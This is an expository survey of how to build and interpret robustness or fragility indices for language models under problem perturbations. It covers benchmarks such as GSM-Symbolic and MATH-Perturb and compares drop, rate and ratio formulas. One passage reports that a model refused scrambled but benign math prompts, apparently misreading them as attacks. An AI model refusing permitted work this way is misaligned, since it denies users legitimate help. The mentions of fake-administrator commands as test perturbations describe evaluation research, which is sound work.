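# Measuring how language model performance falls when problems change: the design and reading of distribution-shift indices

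## What a distribution-shift index measures

A distribution-shift index is a number that describes how much, or how fast, a language model's performance falls when the problems it faces differ from those in its ordinary test. Researchers publish such numbers under many names, including "robustness score", "performance drop rate" and "fragility index". People often choose between models by test score, then use them on questions that were never in the test, worded in ways its makers did not think of. The test score alone does not show how much worse a model will do on those questions.

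### Benchmarks, variants and shifts

Language models are usually tested on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Accuracy is the share of those problems that a model gets right. The makers of a benchmark sample its problems from a larger mix, called the problem distribution, which includes how many problems concern money or time, how long they are, and how large their numbers are. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of problems on which a model was tested and the mix it is now given. Some shifts are unplanned. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that changes in language, subject and task can lower a language model's accuracy, sometimes abruptly, as when the text moves into specialist jargon.

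Researchers make other shifts on purpose, by rewriting benchmark problems. Take this one:

> A pen costs 3 dollars. Mia buys 4 pens and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?

The answer is 8 dollars. Here are two rewrites:

> Mia hands over a 20-dollar note for 4 pens at 3 dollars each. What change does she receive?

> A pen costs 7 dollars. Mia buys 5 pens and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get?

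The original problem is the seed problem, each rewrite is a variant, and the rule or edit that produces a variant is a perturbation. Rewording the sentences is a meaning-preserving perturbation because the task and the correct answer stay the same. Strictly speaking, changing the numbers is not meaning-preserving because the answer changes to 15 dollars, but anyone who can solve the seed problem should also be able to solve the variant.

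GSM-Symbolic, a well-known example of number-swapping, is a 2024 benchmark that turned problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. When a clause irrelevant to the answer was also inserted (for example, that two of Mia's pens are blue), accuracy among models of that time fell by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026).

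A rewritten problem can make a model answer wrongly even when it doesn't look hard to a person. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, a problem about the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The model answered correctly, and did so again when they phrased the request politely and when they moved the shelf into an artist's studio. When they expanded the request into a series of smaller questions that ended by asking for the same total, the model replied that it had too little information. A flip is a change like this, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, between a model's answers to a seed problem and its variant.

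### Level, drop and rate

The clean score is a model's accuracy on the original problems, and the shifted score is its accuracy on the variants or on a new mix of problems. "Robustness" can refer to at least three quantities based on these scores. The level is the shifted score itself. The drop is the clean score minus the shifted score, in percentage points. The rate is the drop divided by the severity, which is the size of the shift on a stated scale.

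The model with the higher level under a shift can also have the larger drop. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) describe one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's level is still one point higher, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

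Adding severity can reverse the order again. The scores below are invented, and "text changed" is the share of each problem's text that the perturbation altered.

| | Clean score | Shifted score (level) | Drop | Text changed | Drop per 1% of text changed (rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 10% | 0.8 points |
| Model B | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 30% | 0.6 points |

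The two models tie on level. Model A has the smaller drop, but Model B has the smaller rate, because its 18-point loss came on variants that differed three times as much from their seed problems as Model A's did. A school that will give the model problems just like the variants can use the level alone. The rate is more useful to someone who expects inputs to keep drifting away from the benchmark.

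Dividing by severity assumes that the loss grows in proportion to severity. In the example, nobody has tested Model A at 30% severity. If all its losses come from the first few edits, it will still score 72% there, and its rate will fall to about 0.27 points even though the model hasn't changed. When both models are tested on the same variants at a single severity, dividing both drops by the same number cannot change their order, so a rate adds information only when the tests cover more than one severity.

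A low starting score causes a different problem for both drops and rates, because a model that solves few problems can lose only a few. Thakur and colleagues counted a problem as lost if the model solved the original wording and failed at least one rewording. By that count, Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, lost only 9 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, the smallest loss of the eight models they tested. But it had solved only 9% of the problems in their original wording, and it failed at least one rewording of every problem it had solved. Effective robustness is one attempt to account for the starting score. It compares a model's shifted score with the score that a line fitted to other models predicts from its clean score.

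### A rate needs a scale

The distance between two word problems has no natural unit, so researchers use a proxy to measure how severe a change is. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the share of the character sequence that changed, calculated as one minus the ratio of twice the number of matching characters to the combined length of the two texts. This measure is easy to compute and reproduce, but a paragraph of harmless padding changes many characters, while a short instruction to ignore the question and add up the numbers may do far more damage. Golsefid therefore grades conflicting instructions on a separate five-step scale of explicitness, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. Questions made unanswerable are sorted into five categories that are not ranked by severity. Even this study,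 which was designed around severity, has no single scale for all its perturbations.

The lack of a measured distance between levels affects how the results can be read. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, Golsefid reports 98% accuracy on unchanged problems and 65% at the fifth and highest level, with most of the loss occurring between the fourth and fifth levels. The fifth level also includes questions with impossible premises, which the model should refuse to answer. Part of the drop therefore comes from a change in the kind of problem, and an average loss per level would wrongly attribute some of it to the milder edits.

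In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed typos, Yoda-style word order and translations into French and Spanish on a single scale. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model's predictions, as a proxy for how unlike the training data the text is. They then measured how well true statements could be separated from false ones using the model's internal activity or its output probabilities, and fitted a line to that performance against average perplexity. Their measure of robustness is the slope of this line, the rate at which performance changes with perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, one of these methods gave a standardized slope of roughly −0.45 on simple true-or-false statements and −1.76 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same model can therefore look fairly sturdy or quite brittle depending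 on which problems are altered.

Severity can also describe whole collections of problems. One scale in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) is the likelihood that a randomly chosen new prompt is representative of the old collection, where 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean more shift. Values on that scale can't be converted to perplexity or to the share of characters changed, so a published rate means little without its scale.

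Most published robustness figures leave out the severity of the change, so they measure only a drop in performance. Much of the reason is that most studies, according to Golsefid's review of earlier work, apply each perturbation at a single intensity, which gives one point and no curve. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, tested how well seventeen models, most of them from 2024, predicted the output of short programs before and after edits that did not change the programs' behavior. Renaming the variables and functions lowered scores by 4.6 points on average, rewriting the conditions by 1.6, and inserting useless code by 6.5. These drops are valid, but they don't show whether useless code is a worse kind of disturbance than renaming or whether the test simply applied it at a higher intensity.

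An index's name does not reliably show whether it is a drop or a rate. The "Performance Drop Rate" in *PromptRobust* (2023) is a relative drop, the drop divided by the clean score, and its formula does not include severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the robustness of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) as accuracy under perturbation divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1. On that formula, Model A above scores 0.90 and Model B 0.80. Because of the cap, an agent that improves under perturbation gets the same score as one that stays level. On one fixed set of variants, a drop requires fewer assumptions than a rate, and it becomes misleading only when drops from tests of different severity are compared.

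### No standard index, and several meanings of "fragility"

There is no standard index. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so one has to state which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which perturbations. Their context is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metrics or thresholds. The choice of formula does not always matter in practice. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports similar trends from the consistency of a model's outputs, the standard deviation of its scores across variants, and the Performance Drop Rate. However, the two invented models show that such agreement is not guaranteed in other experiments.

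"Fragility" has more meanings than any of the other names. In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) define a classifier's Fragility Index as a worst-case rate, the smallest k for which expected loss never exceeds a target plus k times the size of the shift.

Medical statisticians used the term "fragility index" earlier, with a different meaning. Their index, which Walsh and colleagues proposed in 2014 by extending a 1990 idea of Feinstein's, is the smallest number of trial participants whose outcomes would have to change to reverse the result's statistical significance. *Fragility Measures for Typical Cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2022) works through a simulated trial with 400 people in each arm, where 20 treated participants and 15 controls have the event under study. The difference is not significant (p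 = 0.49). If seven of those 15 controls had not had the event, the difference would have been significant (p = 0.03), so the index has size 7. The paper gives it a minus sign because the original result was not significant. The index can be smaller in real trials. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* (Itaya, Isobe and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 4 across 47 trials with significant results. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) refers to "flipped" patient outcomes, which are unrelated to a model's flips between a seed problem and its variant.

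Papers on language models also use "fragility" for plain losses of accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* does so for the GSM-Symbolic results, and one version of *CodeCrash* has "LLM Fragility" in its title. Thakur and colleagues use the word for answers that flip from right to wrong. *Position* (2026) defines a "fragility rate" as the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher average score fails at least one of three elementary checks, so the rate is a property of a leaderboard.

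Some studies disturb the model and leave the problems unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, adds random noise to a model's internal activity and records the noise level at which a small classifier reading that activity falls below 60% accuracy. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) damages or compresses the model and examines which tasks fail first. Its advice to compare fragility only within one answer format, after correcting for chance, also applies when the problems change. On four-option questions, a fall from 90% to 25% is a complete collapse, because guessing alone scores 25%.

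Indices differ even in whether a high value is good or bad. A high value is bad on Cui and colleagues' Fragility Index, but good on the fragility index used in medicine and for the critical noise level in Reblitz-Richardson's test. The only safe way to identify an index is therefore by its formula.

Building and reading one takes roughly these steps:

1. Choose the shift, write the variants and check their answers.
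2. Score the model on seed problems and variants, and compute the drop.
3. Grade the severity of each change, if the index is to be a rate.
4. Bound the worst loss, if the application calls for a guarantee.
5. Adjust for the model's clean score.
6. Check the result for noise and for causes other than the intended shift.
7. Decide whether to combine different kinds of shift into one score.
8. Compare models on accuracy and index together.

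## Choosing the shift and making the changed problems

The makers of an index must first decide which change it should represent. A company that runs a homework helper may care most about typos and clumsy phrasing. Someone who suspects that a model memorized a benchmark would change the numbers in the problems, and someone who wants to use a model on next year's exam needs problems that resemble that exam. The makers then have to decide who or what will write the variants and how to ensure that each is fair and has a correct answer.

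### Four kinds of change

The table applies four kinds of change to the earlier problem about Mia's pens, whose answer is 8 dollars.

| Kind of change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | A pen csots 3 dollars. Mia buys 4 pens and pays wiht a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? | 8 dollars |
| New numbers or names | A pen costs 2 dollars. Omar buys 7 pens and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does he get? | 36 dollars |
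| Edit that makes the old method fail | A pen costs 3 dollars, and every third pen is free. Mia takes 4 pens and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? | 11 dollars |
| New source | A question about bus fares from an exam that appeared after the model's training | Its own answer |

On the free-pen problem, the old method (multiply 3 by 4, subtract from 20) still gives 8, which is now wrong.

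### Surface edits

Typos, rewording, new layouts and irrelevant added sentences all preserve a problem's meaning. They suit an index meant to describe messy input from real users, though some are far from anything a user would type. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 scripted edits to the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. One edit reverses the order of the words. Another writes the problem into a grid, left to right across the first row, right to left across the second, and so on. For almost every edit, the prompt explains the rule in plain English, so the model has to decode the text and then solve the problem.

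The drop in accuracy, averaged over the edits, varied widely among the eight models. It was 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two small open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. Because a drop of about 50% can come from failed decoding or reasoning in one model and mostly from refusals in another, it is useful to count refusals separately.

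The benchmark poorly represents the errors of careless typing. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the snaking line ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the gap comes from reading the grid.

More ordinary edits can also make a frontier model less reliable on particular problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research competition, gives an olympiad problem that GPT-5.2 always solved in its original wording but only 60% of the time after a rephrasing. On another problem, typos lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such drops occur but not how common they are.

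### New numbers in a template

Swapping numbers and names tests whether a model can repeat a method on fresh values. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made their templates from 100 GSM8K problems. In one of those problems, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the number of toys to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube (14). The procedure works like this:

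1. Mark the parts that can change. Sophie's name, the word "nephew" and the numbers become empty slots.
2. Give each slot a list or range of values. The nephew can become a cousin or a brother, and the number of blocks can be anything from 5 to 99.
3. Write the conditions that keep the problem sensible. Here the blocks, animals, rings and balls must add up to the total. Many other templates require one number to divide another, so that the answer is whole.
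4. Rewrite the worked solution with the same slots, so that code can calculate the answer to any variant.
5. Put the original values back in. They must satisfy the conditions and give the original answer.
6. Fill the slots at random. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each template, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 problems.

The ranges in step 2 affect how hard the arithmetic is. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic, so they aimed for numbers close to the originals. In the Sophie template, however, the answer ranges from 85 to 199, while the original answer was 14. They report a separate check that the models could still do arithmetic reliably over the wider ranges. Without such a check, a drop in accuracy could come from harder arithmetic.

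Their results are dated, since the 25 models they tested are from 2024 or earlier. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, scored 87.0% on the seed problems and an average of 79.1% on the variants. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names didn't lower Gemma's score (88.6%), but changing only the numbers lowered it to 83.1%. When a template changes both names and numbers, testing each change separately shows which one lowers the score.

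The paper also reports two different drops for some models. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, scored 82.5% on the variants, which is 6.5 points below a clean score of 89.0% in one comparison and 4.8 points below a clean score of 87.3% in another. No model can score 87.3% in a single run on 100 problems, so the second clean score presumably comes from the full GSM8K test. An index should take its clean score from the same seed problems as its variants, because otherwise the drop includes any difference between the two samples.

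### Edits that make the old method fail

Changing just a number in a problem can make the original solution method fail. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, changing as little text as possible. The original method still solves the simple variant but fails on the hard one. After quality checks, each set contained 279 problems. Every variant has a different answer from the original problem, so a model cannot score by repeating a memorized answer.

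In one seed problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard variant puts the presenters in order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must then be consecutive with the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved this variant in half of 20 attempts. In some of the failed attempts, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

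The two strongest models in the study, both released in 2024, scored as follows:

| | Original | Simple set | Hard set | Drop, original to hard | Drop, simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% | 15.78 points | 16.49 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% | 14.33 points | 12.90 points |

Huang, Guo and colleagues report drops of 16.49 and 12.9 in their abstract, measured from the simple set to the hard set. This comparison is sensible because both sets are newly edited text, but a reader could easily mistake the figures for drops from the original benchmark. The choice of perturbation matters much more here than the choice of baseline, since o1-mini would have scored as perfectly robust on an index built only on the simple set.

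The hard variants call for more advanced mathematics, so some of the drop may reflect ordinary difficulty.

### Problems from a new source

Newly written problems are the most realistic test for anyone who will use a model on future problems. In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite results OpenAI reported for its 2024 o1 models, which scored 0.74 on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 but 0.50 on the 2024 exam, held after the models' training data ended. The median human score was 5.0 in 2024 and 4.81 in earlier years, so the exam had not become harder for people. Huang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

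The weakness of this approach is that new problems have no seed problems, so researchers can compare two averages but cannot count flips. Any difference in topic or difficulty between the two collections affects the measured drop. The 2024 exam also supplied only 30 problems.

Štefánik and colleagues plan to combine new problems with templates. Half of their 180 olympiad-level problems have never appeared on the internet. The organizers are writing a symbolic solution for each problem, which code can use to generate variants, including variants of the unpublished problems.

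### Who or what makes the variants

Scripts take little effort to run and do the same thing every time, but they can accidentally damage a problem. Mathematical text is full of backslashes, and when a script reverses a string, a backslash can land in front of the letter b. Some software reads that pair as a backspace and deletes a character. Golikov and colleagues prevented this by inserting spaces, and they cleaned the original problems in the same way, so the original and shifted problems differ only by the edit under study.

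People can write variants that no simple script could, including the hard ones in *MATH-Perturb*, but they are slow. Twelve annotators produced a few hundred pairs. Language models are a compromise between scripts and people, and the safest designs restrict them as tightly as possible.

The numeric-remapping method in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automates the template procedure. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in all. A language model first writes the calculation as a formula, a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2. If the formula does not return the known answer, the program discards the problem. The language model then proposes new values, here a = 30 and d = 5, and code calculates the new answer, 36. The language model also lists the wording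 changes needed, such as "half as many" to "a fifth as many", and code makes only those changes, so the rest of the question stays the same.

Barker and colleagues used only seed problems that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had already solved. On 732 remapped GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.84%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.60% and Gemma 4 31B 74.18%. All three scored above 96% on MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter, more regular word problems, so the effect of new numbers depends heavily on the benchmark.

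The drops in the study need correcting because Barker and colleagues subtract every model's score from 100%, although only GPT-OSS had solved all the seed problems. Their method gives Gemma 4 a "conditional drop" of 25.82 points and GPT-OSS one of 12.16. But Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 surviving problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma 4's real drop is at most about 12 points, roughly the same as GPT-OSS's. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of at most about 7 points, where the study reports 19.40.

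A template can produce far more variants than anyone can test, so researchers also have to choose which to use. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) compared choosing variants at random with searching for difficult ones. They first recorded a model's internal activity on variants it had answered correctly. When the activity on another variant was far from this reference group, the model's answer was usually wrong, so they used the distance to estimate difficulty. Their search changed one slot in the template at a time and kept the variants with the largest distances.

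Performance fell much more on searched variants of GSM8K problems than on random ones. Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 model, dropped 2.2% on random variants and 9.0% on searched ones. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B dropped 9.7% and 17.6%, respectively. The drop on random variants estimates the loss on a typical rewrite, while the drop on searched variants is closer to the worst the template allows. Because the search adapts to each model, two models' searched drops come from different problems and are harder to compare.

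### Checking the variants

A variant with a wrong answer key makes a correct model look wrong. Suppose that 5% of the variants have wrong keys. A model that solves every seed problem and every variant gets a clean score of 100% and a shifted score of 95%, so it appears to lose 5 points when it has lost nothing. In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model truly solves a share *s* of the variants, then

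apparent drop = true drop + *e* × *s*

This assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as a bad key, and that bad keys are equally common among the variants the model can solve and those it can't.

Since the error grows with *s*, wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores the most, and they can reverse a comparison. If Model A's true score falls from 98% to 96% and Model B's from 60% to 57%, B has lost more. But with 5% of the keys wrong, A appears to lose 6.8 points and B 5.85, which makes A look more fragile.

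When a problem's numbers change, code should calculate the new answer from a formula that has already reproduced the original one. The problem's text also has to match the formula. Barker and colleagues describe a problem that mentions "a capacity of two people each" and later says that "the rest each had two people". If a program changes only the first phrase, the question no longer matches its answer.

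The code can also be wrong. Štefánik and colleagues print a template for a triangle problem in which the answer is m + n, where m/n is a certain length in lowest terms. Their code calculates the length as a decimal and looks for the nearest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. For sides BC = 101, CA = 130 and AB = 40, which satisfy the template's stated constraints, the exact length is 2,764,471/399,171, so the code as printed would give this variant a wrong answer key and a model's correct answer would be marked wrong.

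A paraphrase has to be checked for whether it keeps the original meaning, and recomputation can't do that. Golsefid used several automatic filters, including one that checks that the numbers are preserved. For most kinds of edit, a language model also checks whether the new text entails the original.

Checking entailment in that direction is not enough when a variant adds material. If Mia also has a coupon for 1 dollar off, every fact in the original problem still holds, but her change is now 9 dollars. Golsefid therefore had a language model judge whether added sentences were irrelevant. Of the 5,673 candidates made from the same 100 seed problems as GSM-Symbolic, 4,473 passed the filters. No human checked a sample of these, so the share of bad variants among them is unknown.

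Huang, Yang and colleagues used language models both to move problems into new settings and to verify the results. Three undergraduates then reviewed the variants of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and found that every answer still held, but those variants make up only 120 of the 2,912 in the benchmark. A variant can also be strange even if its answer holds. One turns an equation with logarithms into a story about the growth rates of two plant species, though the plants have nothing to do with the equation.

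Reviewers with little time can start with the problems on which models disagree with the answer key. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random variants of each template, then rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved. For *MATH-Perturb*, a second annotator checked every answer, and the team also reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the key. Finding bad keys this way takes little effort, but it misses any problem on which the model and the annotator made the same mistake.

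**Rejecting ambiguous items.** A detail added as irrelevant must clearly have no effect on the answer. In one problem by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190, and o1-mini was wrong to subtract five. If the five had been rotten, a sensible reader might have subtracted them too, and the problem would have been too ambiguous to keep.

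Strict filters change which kinds of problems are left in the sample. After its final audit, the remapping study kept 94% of its MAWPS problems and 96% of its MultiArith problems, but only 39% of its GSM8K problems. Barker and colleagues think GSM8K's longer and more varied wording made consistent edits harder. The problems that were kept may well be the plainer ones, so the clean score has to be recalculated on only the seed problems whose variants were kept.

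## Computing an index from one clean and one shifted score

After checking the variants and making sure the clean score comes from the same seed problems, evaluators still need to choose a formula for the index. At least six are in use, and the choice can change which of two models appears more fragile. In a hypothetical example, Model A falls from 90% to 81%, and Model B falls from 60% to 51%.

| Index | Formula | Model A | Model B | More fragile |
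|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | clean − shifted | 9 points | 9 points | Tie |
| Relative drop | (clean − shifted) / clean | 10% | 15% | B |
| Retained fraction | shifted / clean | 0.90 | 0.85 | B |
| Error ratio | (1 − shifted) / (1 − clean) | 1.90 | 1.23 | A |
| Fall in log-odds | ln(clean / (1 − clean)) − ln(shifted / (1 − shifted)) | 0.75 | 0.37 | A |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin(√clean) − 2 arcsin(√shifted) | 0.26 | 0.18 | A |

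The formulas take scores as fractions (0.90, not 90), with ln for the natural logarithm and arcsin for the inverse sine in radians.

The drop gives every lost problem the same weight. Each model fails 9 more problems per hundred than before, so the two tie.

The relative drop is the net share of a model's correct answers that it loses when the problems change. A net loss of nine problems is 10% of what Model A could solve and 15% of what Model B could. The retained fraction is one minus the relative drop, so the two always rank models the same way. *PromptRobust* uses the relative drop because its tasks are scored differently, from accuracy to a word-overlap score for translations, and a ratio has no units. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "Relative Degradation".

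The error ratio is the error rate on the shifted problems divided by the error rate on the clean ones. Model A's errors nearly double, from 10 to 19 per hundred, while Model B's grow by less than a quarter.

The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of its odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer. Model A's odds fall from 9 to about 4.3, and Model B's from 1.5 to about 1.04. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so halving the odds always lowers the log-odds by 0.69, whatever the starting score.

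Cohen's h is a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. A gap of a given size produces a larger h near 0% or 100%, where it is easier to tell from chance. By the usual rules of thumb, Model A's 0.26 is a small difference and Model B's 0.18 is a very small one.

### Counting right answers or wrong answers

The relative drop and the error ratio lead to different conclusions because the first compares the 9-point drop with clean accuracy and the second compares it with the clean error rate. For Model A, 9 points is a tenth of the clean accuracy (90%) but nine tenths of the clean error rate (10%).

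Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces it to Sheps's 1958 article "Shall we count the living or the dead?" He also notes that applying one group's ratio to another group can give impossible results. For example, if a model already fails 60% of problems, multiplying that rate by Model A's error ratio of 1.90 gives a predicted failure rate of 114%.

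Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, showed when the choice of measure matters. If the ratio of successes and the ratio of failures agree about which group changed more, the plain difference and the odds ratio also agree with them. When they drew all four rates at random between 0 and 1, the two ratios disagreed in one case out of six. They advise calculating both ratios, discussing any disagreement, and reporting the underlying rates.

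The odds ratio is the product of the accuracy ratio and the error ratio, which is why log-odds agree with the error ratio for strong models. Model A's log-odds fall by 0.75, of which 0.11 comes from the accuracy ratio and 0.64 from the error ratio. For Model B, the parts are 0.16 and 0.20.

The disagreement occurs with real models too. *GSM-Plus* (2024), a set of rewritten GSM8K problems, reports results for two models from 2023. GPT-4 fell from 93.25% to 85.58%, and LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model, fell from 13.42% to 8.12%. LLaMA's relative drop was almost five times GPT-4's (39.49% against 8.23%), but GPT-4 lost more percentage points (7.67 against 5.30). GPT-4's error rate also more than doubled, while LLaMA's grew by 6%.

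### Scores near 0% and 100%

On some indices, the size of a one-point loss depends on the starting accuracy. The relative drop in accuracy is 1% for a fall from 99% to 98%, but 50% for a fall from 2% to 1%. Errors double in the first case and grow by only 1% in the second. The change in log-odds is 0.70 and Cohen's h is 0.08 in both cases, because these two indices treat the ends of the scale alike.

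When the clean score is near 100%, the relative drop is almost the same as the drop in points, because it is that drop divided by a number close to 1. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 14 model settings on grade-school problems with new storylines. On the variants that combine a new storyline with new numbers, GPT-5.1 at its minimal reasoning setting lost 11.26 points, a relative drop of 11.61%.

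Printing both the drop and the relative drop also lets readers check the figures, because a relative drop can never be smaller than the drop it comes from. For Llama 3.1 405B on another set, Singh and colleagues' table lists a drop of 6.84 points and a relative drop of 6.01%, which cannot come from the same pair of scores. The figures conflict possibly because their accuracy formula averages at least five runs per problem, while their relative-drop formula does not.

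The error ratio is undefined when the clean score is 100%, and log-odds are undefined when either score is 0% or 100%. Cohen's h is defined at every score. A common fix for the other two indices is to add 0.5 to both the right and wrong answer counts for each score, but the result then depends heavily on that arbitrary 0.5.

Low clean scores make the relative drop erratic. In one experiment, *PromptRobust* tested Vicuna, an open-weight chat model from 2023, on prompts altered to mislead T5, a Google model. For an attack that swaps words for similar ones, the average relative drop was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 percentage points. Since a relative drop cannot exceed 100%, a spread that wide requires at least one very large negative value, from a prompt with a clean score below about 7%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how Vicuna reacted to a typical prompt.

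Retained fractions above 1 need the same caution. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) replaced half the frames of short videos with black ones, and the score of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL rose by a third. Such gains came mostly from clips on which models had done badly before the change, so Osmanli and colleagues do not count them as better physical reasoning.

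### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the bottom of the useful range is the guessing rate (25% with four options). The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate *c* and stretches what remains back to the full scale:

corrected score = (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

*Scores Normalization*, a guide to Hugging Face's model leaderboard, gives the example of a 60% score on a four-option test, which becomes 46.67% after normalization.

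With both scores corrected, the retained fraction becomes (shifted − *c*) / (clean − *c*). *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses this version, on which 100% means no loss and 0% means a fall to the level of guessing. If Models A and B had taken a four-option test, the correction would raise A's relative drop from 10% to 14% and B's from 15% to 26%. Their absolute drops would still be equal, at 12 points instead of 9. The error ratios would not change, because the correction multiplies the clean and shifted error rates by the same factor.

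The correction matters most for weak models. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 30% to 27% is a relative drop of 10% before correction and 60% after it, because the model started only 5 points above guessing. When the divisor is this small, a few lucky answers can change the result a lot, so it is safer to leave such a model out of the ranking.

Three details can spoil the correction:

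- **Scores below the guessing rate.** Hugging Face sets these to zero, which is harmless on a leaderboard. In an index it hides part of the fall, and if the clean score becomes zero there is nothing to divide by.
- **Questions with different numbers of options.** MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, nominally has ten options per question. The forum user ekurtic, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, pointed out that about 17% of its questions have between three and nine. *MuseBench* (2026) handles such a mix by correcting each question separately. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer costs 1/3 on a four-option question and 1/9 on a ten-option one.
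- **A lean toward one answer.** A perturbation may make a model choose "B" more often without destroying what it knows. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* therefore also reports a centered accuracy. It subtracts each answer's average score over all questions, then takes the answer with the highest remaining score. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

### The case against the performance drop rate

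In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) argue that the relative drop is poorly suited to measuring the effect of everyday changes such as typos, stray capitals and paraphrases. These changes can raise a model's score as well as lower it, and the relative drop gives gains far more weight than losses. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%, so one such rise cancels eight such falls in an average.

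Their other objection is that the relative drop is undefined when the original score is 0 and the variants' score is higher. This is rare for a whole benchmark but common for single problems, because the model gets the original either right or wrong. Ackerman and colleagues compare each seed problem with the average over its variants, then average over the problems. Researchers who do this with the relative drop have to discard the undefined cases.

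Suppose a model solves five of ten seed problems, and each has one variant. On the variants, it loses one of those five and gains one of the others, so its total is still five and the relative drop between the totals is 0%. If the drop is calculated for each problem separately, it is 100% for the lost problem, 0% for eight others, and undefined for the gained problem, so the average of the nine defined values is about 11%. When each original has a single right-or-wrong score, every gain is undefined, so the average can show only losses.

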